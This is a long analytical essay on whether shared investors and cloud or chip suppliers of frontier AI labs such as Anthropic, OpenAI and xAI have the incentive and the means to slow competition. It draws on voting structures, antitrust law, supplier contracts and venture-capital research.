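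Musk has further protection. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to SpaceX three days before the listing to object to its voting rules. Holders of Class B shares elect 51% of the directors in a separate vote, and keep that right as long as a single Class B share exists. Only Class B shareholders can vote to remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called that provision "not common", since boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive. The letter does not seem to have cost Musk any votes. Organisations like the Council are about as close as the shared owners come to speaking collectively, and SpaceX was able to ignore it.

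Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with 13% of the shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. The shareholders could not persuade Meta to deal with a risk that turned out to be very expensive for Meta itself. An investor who wanted Meta to compete less hard with Google would have a much weaker case.

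At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have held a little over half the votes between them in recent years. This limits the fund families' influence, but Google's own stake in Anthropic still affects its incentives. If Google ran the $100 million raid against Anthropic, it would gain $20 million and lose $16.4 million on its Anthropic shares, so it would still go ahead, but only narrowly. Microsoft would not do the same to OpenAI, because it would lose at least $27 million on its larger stake there. Both companies own these shares themselves, so the effect doesn't depend on who controls their votes.

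Microsoft has one class of share and no controlling shareholder. Fund families that also own shares in Alphabet and Meta are among its largest voters, and together with other institutions they could in principle replace its board.

The table compares the weights under the two assumptions. For Meta, it again assumes three fund families with 8% of each company.

| Whose decision | Which rival | Weight if shares were votes | Weight with actual votes |
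|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Meta | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Meta | Alphabet | About 0.5 | About 0.1, or 0 if Zuckerberg's majority decides everything |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | About 0.16 | Less than 0.01 |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | About 0.08 | 0 |
| SpaceX | Meta | About 0.01 | Practically 0 |

### Board seats and the rule against shared directors

Investors can have influence without shareholder votes, most directly through a board seat or an observer, who can attend meetings and read the board's papers but cannot vote. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has neither at Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI from late 2023 but gave up the role in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Apple was reportedly about to take a similar role but did not.

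Board seats at competing labs would help a shared owner most, but American law discourages them. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law of 1914, forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations above a size threshold, which every frontier lab exceeds. The government does not have to show that the overlap did harm. The antitrust agencies also apply the rule when an investment firm puts two different people on the two boards, on the theory that both act for the firm. The usual remedy is that someone resigns.

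Section 8 covers directors and officers, but it is doubtful whether it covers observers. It also exempts companies that barely compete, for example when either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. Amazon's total sales are so large that sales of its own AI models might be under 2%. Section 8 might therefore allow an Amazon executive to sit on Anthropic's board, in which case Amazon lacks a seat because of the terms of its investment.

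Few AI cases have tested any of this. Reid Hoffman, an investor who was also a Microsoft director, left OpenAI's board in 2023, citing possible conflicts with his other AI investments. Musk later alleged in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the positions held by Hoffman and Microsoft's observer had violated Section 8. Both had left by then, and the judge denied Musk a preliminary injunction in March 2025. No court appears to have found that a frontier lab violated the rule.

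Section 8 also does not prevent links between a lab and a large asset manager, because the two do not compete. Adebayo Ogunlesi joined OpenAI's board in January 2025 while he was also a director of BlackRock, one of the biggest common owners in the world. He sits on OpenAI's board as an individual, and nothing suggests that he speaks for BlackRock's portfolio. Still, a shared owner's view could reach a private lab through this kind of connection without a vote.

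Section 7 of the same Act does more to keep shared owners passive. It restricts share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but exempts people who buy only as an investment and do not use their shares to bring about that result. A fund that used its votes to make labs compete less would lose the exemption. A fund that asked a single lab for better testing before release, because an accident would hurt that lab's own shareholders, would face much less legal risk.

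### Confidential information

A shared owner would need to know what the labs are planning before it could act usefully on a preference for a slower race. In 2024 OpenAI tried to limit that knowledge. While raising $6.6 billion, it asked its investors not to fund five rivals, according to Neowin's *OpenAI tells investors not to invest in competing AI startups*. The five included Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had started. Neowin says the request was not legally binding.

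Altman later said that OpenAI had not forbidden such investments, but had warned investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. A non-passive investor typically has a board seat, regular private briefings or some say in decisions, whereas a passive investor only supplies money.

The warning doesn't seem to have kept investors loyal, since many firms now own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. It made investors choose between involvement in a rival and inside knowledge of OpenAI, but did not threaten the stakes themselves. Someone with a small passive stake in each lab could keep both, but would have little influence over either. OpenAI presumably wanted to protect its plans. Antitrust lawyers would probably approve, since a shared investor who knows both companies' plans could easily act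 as a go-between for collusion.

A listing narrows this channel further. Under an SEC rule called Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important information to selected investors must generally give it to everyone, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. The fund families that own Anthropic shares now receive detailed quarterly accounts, far more than most of its private shareholders used to see. They can learn from these how much Anthropic spends on computing but, like everyone else, are unlikely to learn when the next model will be ready.

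### Private pressure

The best evidence that investors can overrule a formal governance structure comes from OpenAI in November 2023. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do because the directors owed no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares.

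So the investors had some influence that week despite having a control weight of zero on paper. But much of the pressure came from the staff, most of whom threatened to leave for Microsoft, and an index fund cannot make that threat. The investors also wanted their one lab back at full speed, not softer competition between labs. Microsoft did not invest in Anthropic until two years later, and Thrive Capital, another large backer, has never invested in it. Anthropic's investors and customers called its general counsel that same weekend to ask whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. They seem to have been worried that a board might disrupt the company, rather than hoping for one that would slow it down.

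Large fund managers have a quieter method, meeting executives to explain how they intend to vote, but legal risk has made them careful about it. Shareholders with more than 5% of a listed company can use a short disclosure form only if they are not trying to influence control of the company. In February 2025 SEC staff said that an investor might lose the right to use the short form by pressing managers to adopt a policy under threat of voting against directors. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly suspended their meetings with companies. A fund manager that asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to release models more slowly would also risk a lawsuit like the one over coal.

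### The next funding round

A private lab that needs money has to listen to its funders. Their leverage depends on how badly the lab needs the money and whether anyone else would provide it.

Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. Mowshowitz calculates from its prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before its listing brought in more. But it has also promised to spend about $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash, so it will probably need outside money again. Amazon has already agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, with each $5 billion instalment depending on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. This gives Amazon, the largest shared owner, a way to influence Anthropic's pace, but the targets reward expansion.

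OpenAI looks more exposed, because reluctant investors have already made it lower its latest fundraising target, which leaves it with less to spend whatever their reasons. But an investor who withheld money to slow OpenAI would also have to stop others from investing instead. One venture firm cannot do that, though Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia might come closer if they acted together. An agreement among investors to withhold money from a lab would raise obvious antitrust problems.

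Listing weakens this channel because a public company can sell shares to anyone at the market price, and nobody has to approve the buyer. Investor contracts that grant board seats and private briefings also usually end when a company lists. Shareholders instead get annual votes and the right to sell at any time. At most of these labs the votes have no effect, so shareholders can only exert pressure by selling. If enough funds sold, the share price would fall and the lab would find it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. But funds trade Anthropic shares based on what they expect Anthropic to earn. Taking profitable customers from OpenAI would normally raise Anthropic's share price, so the market rewards the behaviour that a common owner is supposed to dislike.

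### Would managers hold back without being told?

Some economists reply that the focus on votes and meetings is misplaced, because competition could soften without anyone giving an order. Managers usually know who their largest shareholders are. If those shareholders own shares across the whole industry, they have little reason to demand an aggressive campaign against a rival, reward one with a bonus or back an activist who wants one. Managers who would rather not compete hard can then avoid it.

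That is plausible for a company whose managers depend on diversified shareholders for their jobs and pay, but most of the labs are not like that. Anthropic's founders cannot lose a general vote. Each sold only about 1.4% of their holding in the offering and still held about 240 million shares afterward, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they may care less than most people about an extra billion dollars, but nothing known about their holdings gives them a reason to protect OpenAI's profits. The SpaceX shares that Musk has yet to earn give him a strong incentive to make the company grow, and Zuckerberg's fortune is mostly in Meta. These people have their own reasons to move fast, so fund managers will not slow them down by staying quiet.

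Independent directors might be more open to the argument. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, directly holds 9,410 of its shares, worth less than $1 million, and probably has far more invested elsewhere. Directors like him may have portfolios closer to an index fund's than to a founder's. It is unclear whether this affects how they vote on a training budget, and the trust or the founders choose them in any case.

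A founder may also want a slower race for reasons unrelated to shareholders. Amodei argued publicly in September 2026 for slowing frontier development. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company will not slow down on its own, so most of the slowdown would have to happen across the industry. Common ownership could help with that only if it also slowed the labs that Anthropic is worried about, and the shared owners have almost no voting power at OpenAI and SpaceX.

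The reply works best for Microsoft. Its directors face a real election every year, its chief executive has no controlling stake, and the funds that vote on the board also own shares in most of its listed rivals. If common ownership softens competition anywhere at the frontier, the effect should appear first in how Microsoft competes with Alphabet and Meta. But Microsoft also rents computing power to AI companies and owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so even a board that did what its diversified shareholders wanted might decide that they would earn more from a faster race.

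## Do cloud and chip companies that invest in several labs want a slower race?

The largest shared owners of the labs are also their suppliers, so they earn money from selling computing power as well as from their shares. A slower race might make Amazon's 14.7% stake in Anthropic more valuable by saving Anthropic money, but Anthropic would otherwise have spent some of that money with Amazon.

### How the suppliers earn money from the labs

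By the time Anthropic filed to go public, Amazon had put about $18 billion into it and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Both companies rent their in-house chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, to Anthropic. They and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on its resale service, so it presumably collects a fee whichever lab a customer prefers. Nvidia owns part of both labs and sells chips to most of the companies that rent computing power to them.

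The suppliers have also made a lot of money on their shares in the labs, at least on paper. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, puts the gain on Amazon's Anthropic stake at $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and similar gains at Alphabet at about $28.7 billion. By comparison, Amazon's entire cloud business, AWS, made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter. These companies therefore have good reason to care about the value of their shares, but that doesn't necessarily make them want a slower race, because investors value Anthropic at over a trillion dollars in the expectation that it will keep growing quickly.

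Seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of nonvoting shares alongside Anthropic's listing, at the same price as the public. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* gives the amounts: $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory-chip maker Micron, and $500 million from TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and others. Google's $10 billion counted towards an earlier commitment, as NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* reports, so only $16 billion was new money. TSMC's board also approved investing up to $500 million in OpenAI.

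### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's report on the November version of the company's prospectus. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter rate. The table lists the main suppliers, with figures from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

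| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Shares bought alongside the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in rent for Google-designed chips, on five-year leases | $1 billion |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $10 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | None |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | None |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | $1 billion |
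| AMD | Probably more than $20 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Nvidia | Nothing directly, but SpaceX, Microsoft and two smaller firms will rent out its chips under contracts worth up to $251 billion | $10 billion |

For some of these companies, the shares matter much less than the sales. Even at a profit margin of 20%, Microsoft's contract would earn it about $9 billion, nine times what it paid for shares at the listing. Amazon, by contrast, has a stake worth more than $100 billion and a contract minimum of about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic's value fell by a few per cent, Amazon would lose as much as a year's profit from the contract.

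### When would a supplier want restraint?

Suppose OpenAI buys one more dollar of computing from Amazon and uses it to compete with Anthropic. Amazon keeps its margin, the part of the dollar left after the costs of providing the service. Anthropic loses some profit, and Amazon bears 14.7% of that loss through its shares. Amazon would rather OpenAI had not spent the dollar only if

stake in the rival × harm to the rival > margin

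With a margin of 35%, the harm would have to exceed 0.35 ÷ 0.147, or about $2.40 for every dollar that OpenAI spent. AWS's operating margin was 38.7% ($17.8 billion of profit on $46.0 billion of sales), which raises the break-even harm to $2.63. But that margin is an average over all customers, and a lab that buys on this scale probably negotiates a discount.

The table varies the numbers. It uses Amazon's margin for Microsoft and Nvidia as well, which probably understates Nvidia's.

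| Who sells to whom | Rival harmed | Seller's stake in the rival | Margin | Harm per dollar above which the seller prefers restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to OpenAI | Anthropic | 14.7% | 20% | $1.36 |
| Amazon to OpenAI | Anthropic | 14.7% | 38.7% | $2.63 |
| Amazon to OpenAI, if Amazon converted all its notes | Anthropic | 23.8% | 38.7% | $1.63 |
| Amazon to Anthropic | OpenAI | 6% | 38.7% | $6.45 |
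| Microsoft to Anthropic | OpenAI | 23–27% | 38.7% | $1.43–1.68 |
| Nvidia to Anthropic | OpenAI | 3.6% | 38.7% | $10.75 |

Anthropic's accounts give a rough estimate of the harm. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving customers, marketing and fees to partners. If OpenAI earned the same return and took all of that revenue from Anthropic, Anthropic would lose about $1.37 of profit for each dollar OpenAI spent on computing. That is well below Amazon's break-even figure of $2.63 and almost exactly equal to the break-even figure at a 20% margin. The harm to Anthropic is probably lower, since OpenAI would also win business from Google, smaller labs and people who had not used AI before. It could be much higher if a short lead turned into a lasting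 one, because Anthropic would then lose years of profit.

Microsoft comes closest to wanting restraint, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI and also receives a share of its revenue, through 2030 according to Sharma. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, put that share at 20% in 2025. If it is still 20%, Microsoft loses 20 cents when OpenAI loses a dollar of sales, plus about a quarter of the remaining 80 cents if that would all have been profit. The total, roughly 40 cents, is about what Microsoft would earn by selling Anthropic a dollar of computing. Microsoft would therefore break even if each dollar of computing it sold to Anthropic cost OpenAI about a dollar in sales, which is quite possible.

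### When only part of the money comes back

The rule above assumes that the lab spends the whole dollar with one supplier, but in practice labs spread their spending. In the raid described earlier, one lab spends $100 million to win $120 million of profit from another. If OpenAI raids Anthropic, Amazon's shares in the two labs lose a combined $16.4 million. Amazon would earn $38.7 million if OpenAI spent the whole $100 million at AWS, so it needs at least 42% of the spending to break even. It may well get less, because OpenAI also runs systems at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If Anthropic raids OpenAI, Amazon's shares lose only $4.3 million, and 11% of the spending is enough to cover the loss. Amazon accounts for about 12% of Anthropic's total commitments, so it would roughly break even.

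If OpenAI and Anthropic each train a larger model to keep up with the other, they may end up with the same customers and bigger bills. Suppose Anthropic could cut a dollar of this spending because OpenAI did the same. Amazon would gain 14.7 cents through its shares and lose less than 5 cents, its margin on the roughly 12 cents that Anthropic would have spent at AWS. On these numbers, Amazon would favour a mutual cut even though it sells computing to both labs.

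Nvidia would probably oppose a slower race. It would gain 3.6 cents for each dollar OpenAI saved. If Nvidia's margin matched Amazon's, it would lose more than that when at least 10 cents of the dollar would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Chips make up far more than a tenth of the cost of computing, and OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia's. Chipmakers with small stakes in the labs therefore have the clearest interest in a faster race. Nvidia has put $40 billion into the two labs this year.

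Even Amazon's interest in a truce depends on whether the lab can save the money, and Anthropic has already signed many of the contracts. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion, about 31% of its total, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean explains that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but is otherwise just as binding.

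If Anthropic has already paid for the $100 million of computing and has no better use for it, the raid costs nothing more, gains Anthropic $120 million and costs OpenAI $120 million. Anthropic would then go ahead if it put any weight below 1 on OpenAI's profit, compared with a weight below one-sixth if it still had to pay for the computing. A supplier with a guaranteed minimum loses no sales if Anthropic slows down, but Anthropic has little reason to slow down when it has already paid for the computing.

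A shortage of computing also weakens the supplier's objection to restraint. If AWS has more customers than machines, it can rent out whatever one lab gives up and lose almost no profit, so the margin in the rule is close to zero. But the next customer may be another lab. AWS signed new agreements with both OpenAI and Meta in the third quarter, and moving a machine from one to the other does not slow the race.

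### Investors that sell no computing

A purely financial investor earns no margin on the chips or cloud services a lab buys, so any harm the lab's spending does to a rival the investor partly owns is a reason to want less of that spending. A venture firm with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic is one example, but most venture firms own too little of either lab to influence its decisions.

The big fund families are not purely financial investors in this sense, because they also own shares in the labs' suppliers. The family assumed earlier to hold 8% of each large technology company indirectly owns 2.3% of Anthropic through those holdings. When OpenAI spends a dollar at AWS, the family's share of Amazon's margin is 3.1 cents, so the family would prefer restraint only if that dollar of spending cost Anthropic more than about $1.35. The real threshold is higher, because the family also owns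 8% of Nvidia, which supplies some of AWS's chips.

This matters most at Microsoft, the only developer whose board such funds could in principle replace. A fund manager who did these calculations might find that heavy spending on AI benefits the portfolio, at least until the spending stops paying off.

### Suppliers with their own models

Google bears the full loss when a competitor takes customers from its Gemini models. Suppose Anthropic buys $100 million of computing from Google and uses it to take $120 million of profit from Gemini. If Google's margin matched Amazon's, it would earn $38.7 million from the sale and $2.7 million through its Anthropic shares, for a net loss of about $79 million. Google would profit overall only if less than about a third of the $120 million came from Gemini.

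Google sells Anthropic the computing anyway, perhaps because refusing would not stop Anthropic from taking its customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built over several years to move its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If Google refused, Anthropic could probably buy elsewhere, and Google would miss out on the $38.7 million. Each supplier is in much the same position, so none can slow Anthropic by itself, and a joint refusal would obviously violate antitrust law.

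SpaceX is the most striking case because it owns xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic, and has no known stake in Anthropic to offset xAI's losses. In May 2026, Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* reported a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. The two companies have since enlarged the contract, and Tom's Hardware puts the monthly payment at about $3.1 billion at full delivery, which SpaceX expected to reach in December. That is about $37 billion a year, roughly twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. xAI could have used those computers to train its own models, but SpaceX probably expects the rent to be worth more than any harm to xAI's competitive position.

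That contract does give SpaceX some power over Anthropic's pace. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that what they learn about its business could help them compete with it. A supplier that used this power would slow Anthropic down to get ahead of it, and would probably use the computers for its own models. Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk by leasing more capacity in data centres that outside partners will run for it.

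### Do these investments soften competition or pay for it?

Sharma, an economist who runs a group that campaigns for stronger competition policy, argues that these shareholdings dampen competition. One piece of evidence comes from emails that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but supported investing in it. He wrote that "my worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS" (Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses), and worried that OpenAI might then give a rival some big innovation. On this evidence, Microsoft invested partly to keep OpenAI as a customer and away from Amazon.

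Sharma bases much of the legal case on a January 2025 report by the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained shares, rights to revenue and some rights to be consulted, and that the labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they warned that the partnerships could make it harder for a lab to switch suppliers, give the cloud companies sensitive information, and leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. Sharma reads the deals as tying promising labs to the companies they might otherwise displace.

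Eighteen months later, Sharma was still calling for the FTC to bring cases, and welcomed reports that the agency was looking into Microsoft's AI and cloud business. Anthropic has told investors that its ties to the cloud companies have drawn antitrust scrutiny and could draw more. No regulator seems to have forced a supplier to sell its shares in a lab.

The staff's concerns are mostly about who gets to compete. A lab that cannot easily leave its cloud supplier may still train models as fast as it can, and the supplier's money helps it do so. OpenAI said its $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and the accompanying partnerships, would let it "move faster". The funding conditions also encourage growth. Google can tie $30 billion of its Anthropic funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, and Amazon's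 instalments depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic reaches. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay its chip rent and let the 9% interest accumulate instead of asking for cash, which an investor that wanted a slower race would be unlikely to do.

AI Now also argues that cloud companies can charge more for computing if it stays scarce, and that if models become cheaper to run, people will use them more. Either way, a cloud company gains when more people use AI, whichever lab supplies the model.

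The two arguments are partly compatible, because suppliers' money could reduce the number of independent labs and also let the remaining ones spend more. Records of the deals don't show which effect is larger. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents about links between AI companies, and notes that loops of investment and supply can be signs of a healthy industry or of concentration and anti-competitive behaviour. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion a year later, while its suppliers were increasing their investments. Its revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, so some of the increase in spending would have happened without their investment.

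The arguments differ most clearly on what would happen if regulators broke up the holdings. Sharma expects the labs to compete harder and innovate more. If the holdings mainly finance the race, the labs would have less money and might slow down, unless other investors replaced the suppliers. The effect would depend largely on which part of the relationship regulators ended. If they made Amazon sell its Anthropic shares but left the computing contracts alone, Amazon would lose its one financial reason to protect Anthropic from OpenAI but would still earn a margin on everything either lab bought from it.

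## What happened to rival start-ups that shared venture investors?

A venture capital firm usually sells nothing to its start-ups, so it has no profit from computing to weigh against the value of its shares. It often has a board seat, and the start-up typically needs new money every one to three years. If shared owners can slow competition between private companies, the effect should appear among start-ups with the same venture investors. Some studies of drug, medical-device and technology companies found that shared investors held companies back, while others found that they helped them grow.

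### Drug companies: no more money for the laggard

*Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studies American drug start-ups and the venture firms behind them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, published by Taylor's business school, the sample covers 1,045 drug projects in Phase I (the first stage of human trials) at 481 start-ups. About 39% of the start-ups shared a venture investor with a close competitor. After a competitor's similar drug moved ahead in trials, a start-up was less likely to advance its own drug and less likely to raise more venture money if the two companies shared an investor.

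The venture firm NEA, for example, had invested in both Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals by 2012, when each had an obesity drug in Phase I. Rhythm's drug reached Phase II that December. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

NEA also owned part of Rhythm, the leader, so any sales Intarcia took from Rhythm would have come partly at NEA's expense. A venture firm in this position can decline to fund a start-up's next round, without having to persuade anyone to hold back. Other venture firms often did not provide the missing money.

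The shared investor also tried to salvage value from the laggard. Laggards moved into drug categories where they did not overlap with the leader and formed financing alliances with large drug companies already working there. Taylor thinks this can be good for society, because companies in a patent race tend to spend more than the result is worth to everyone else. Drug categories with more common ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture money, but that is only a correlation. The effects were also stronger where there was already little competition, which suggests that investors wanted market power as well as savings.

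The evidence is about the company that has fallen behind. It suggests that a shared investor can take that company out of the race, which reduces total spending, but it gives no reason to think the leader slows down.

Investors can also slow research without owning a stake in a rival. *How Does VC Activism Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that biotech start-ups backed by smaller, more focused venture firms moved more slowly through clinical trials. These start-ups tended to drop projects because something else in their pipeline had priority, rather than because the drug was poor or the money had run out. Some of the slowdown in drug research may therefore come from closely involved investors, whether or not they also back a rival. Taylor and colleagues partly separate this effect from that of shared investors by measuring how a start-up responds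 to one particular rival's progress.

### Surgical devices: information reaches the rival

An investor that backs two rival start-ups knows both companies' plans and can pass on what it learns. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) tested whether this hurts innovation in companies that make devices for minimally invasive surgery. They followed all 147 venture-backed American start-ups in the field over 22 years and counted the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for each.

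Sharing an investor with one competitor was associated with 30% fewer new products in a given year. For the average company, that would mean introducing one product nearly every three years instead of about every two. The effect depended heavily on which company the investor favoured. A start-up's new products fell by 55% if the investor had funded the competitor in more rounds, but hardly changed if it had funded the start-up in more. Similarly, companies located closer to the shared investor than their competitors introduced 21% more products, while those farther away introduced 56% fewer.

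To look for leaked information directly, Pahnke and colleagues counted how often the companies cited each other's patents. Competitors did so about four times as often after they began sharing an investor. Companies that did not compete also cited each other more, but the increase was smaller. The interviews also suggested that information leaked. One interviewee said venture firms were "reselling what they've learned from other companies to the new company".

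The result is less solid than a figure like 30% suggests. When the researchers compared start-ups that shared an investor with a rival to similar start-ups that did not, the difference was in the same direction but only marginally significant. The effect also disappeared when they used the number of ties instead of its logarithm, which they take to mean that the first tie accounts for most of the harm. The weak results may also have come before the shared investor, because an investor may back a second company when the first is already struggling.

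Leaked information slows the company it came from and may speed up the one that receives it. In this sample the slowdowns outweighed any gains, so the average company introduced fewer products.

### Start-ups in general: more money and fewer failures

The most optimistic findings come from the study covering the widest range of industries. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) uses a change in American company law. Directors can be sued for passing a business opportunity they learned of through one company to another. Between 2000 and 2016, eight states allowed companies to waive this liability, which made it safer for a venture firm to back several companies in one industry and sit on their boards.

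Eldar and Grennan followed about 15,000 start-ups from 1995 to 2018. After a state changed its law, start-ups incorporated there became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another start-up in their industry. Founders and lawyers rarely choose a state because of this law, so the change works somewhat like an experiment. From it, they estimate that having a shared investor led to 1.14 more funding rounds, when the median start-up raised two. Start-ups with a shared investor were also more likely to go public or find a buyer, and less likely to fail.

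The gains came through venture investors who sat on start-ups' boards. Start-ups without a venture investor on the board gained little or nothing, while those whose venture director also sat on other start-ups' boards gained the most. Eldar and Grennan conclude that these directors passed useful information between companies and steered each opportunity to the start-up best placed to use it. They also cite Lindsey's earlier finding that start-ups with the same venture investor formed more alliances.

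They admit that they cannot rule out other differences between states that coincided with the new laws. Two start-ups in the same industry may also not compete, in which case a shared investor has good reason to help both. Still, if the estimates are right, shared investors would speed up a race by keeping more companies in it with more money. Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, list faster technological progress among the potential benefits of shared venture investors, which would work against slowing the AI race.

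### Why the findings differ

Leccese (2025) argues in *Strategic Investment in Competitors* that a shared investor will help both companies when they compete weakly and favour one when they compete hard. In his model, a start-up that succeeds alone is worth R to its investor. If both succeed, each is worth R × (1 − φ), where φ is the share of value each loses because the other also succeeded, and ranges from 0.5 to 1.

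Let q₁ and q₂ be the two companies' chances of success. Leaving aside any help the investor gives, it can expect:

- R × (q₁ + q₂ − 2φq₁q₂) if it keeps both companies
- R × q₂ if it shuts down the first

Shutting down the first company therefore pays when q₂ is greater than 1 ÷ 2φ. At φ = 1, where two successes would wipe out each other's profits, the investor should shut down the first company if the second has a better than even chance of success. At φ = 0.75, the second company's chance must be above two-thirds. At φ = 0.5, shutting down the first company never pays, because two successes are worth as much in total as one. Drug patents raise φ because the first company to finish can block the other, whereas two firms in the same broad industry may barely affect each other.

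Leccese then tested the idea on 33,796 technology start-ups that raised their first venture round between 2008 and 2019. A machine-learning method sorted them into about 200 narrow lines of business. About 29% at some point shared their lead investor with an active start-up in the same line. Sequoia, for example, backed the mobile-games companies Pocket Gems in 2010 and Kiwi in 2012.

How rival start-ups fared depended on the order in which a venture firm backed them. Start-ups that joined a firm's portfolio after a competitor raised at least 48% more venture money than start-ups with no such tie. Once the second company joined, the one backed first did worse than the start-ups with no tie. Part of the gap arises because investors choose better the second time, and Leccese tried to separate this effect from the help investors give afterwards. When a firm backed two competitors at about the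 same time, both benefited.

Leccese's results suggest that money moves from one competitor to the other. That shift would not obviously slow or speed a race as a whole, and Leccese does not claim to know the net effect.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic compare

An early version of the drug study by Li, Liu and Taylor lists the circumstances in which shared investors held back competition: few competitors, similar technologies, early-stage projects and investors with larger stakes. They also found stronger effects where research was expensive. Frontier AI has few competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic build similar models, and AI research is extremely expensive. An investor in both labs might therefore have a good reason to want less duplicated spending.

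It is much less clear whether the investor could do anything about it. The financial investors whose holdings in Anthropic have become public own about 0.2% to 1.5% of it, and neither lab is still at an early stage. Venture firms once held far larger stakes in Facebook and Uber, along with board seats. Spark Capital got a seat on Anthropic's board after leading a funding round in 2023, but the New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer does not list Spark among the firms that backed both labs. In any case, one director cannot outvote the rest. Since start-ups without a venture director gained little or nothing in Eldar and Grennan's study, a shared investor with 1% and no seat probably has little effect on either lab, good or bad.

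A venture firm's threat to withhold money is also weaker against an AI lab than against a surgical device start-up. Pahnke and colleagues' interviewees said that a new surgical device takes three to five years and at least $40 million, which a few venture firms can provide or withhold. Sequoia's $3 billion in Anthropic is about 2% of what Anthropic has raised from investors, and would pay for about two months of computing at the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026.

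Venture firms had a chance to block Anthropic's funding early on. One of its investors says more than 20 firms turned the company down, according to the Inquirer article, and it raised its first money from people in the effective altruism movement instead. By around 2023 the labs were deciding who could invest. Sound Ventures, which already owned part of OpenAI, got permission from both Sam Altman and Dario Amodei before it invested in Anthropic. In the device study, by contrast, start-ups had little say over whether their investors later backed a competitor.

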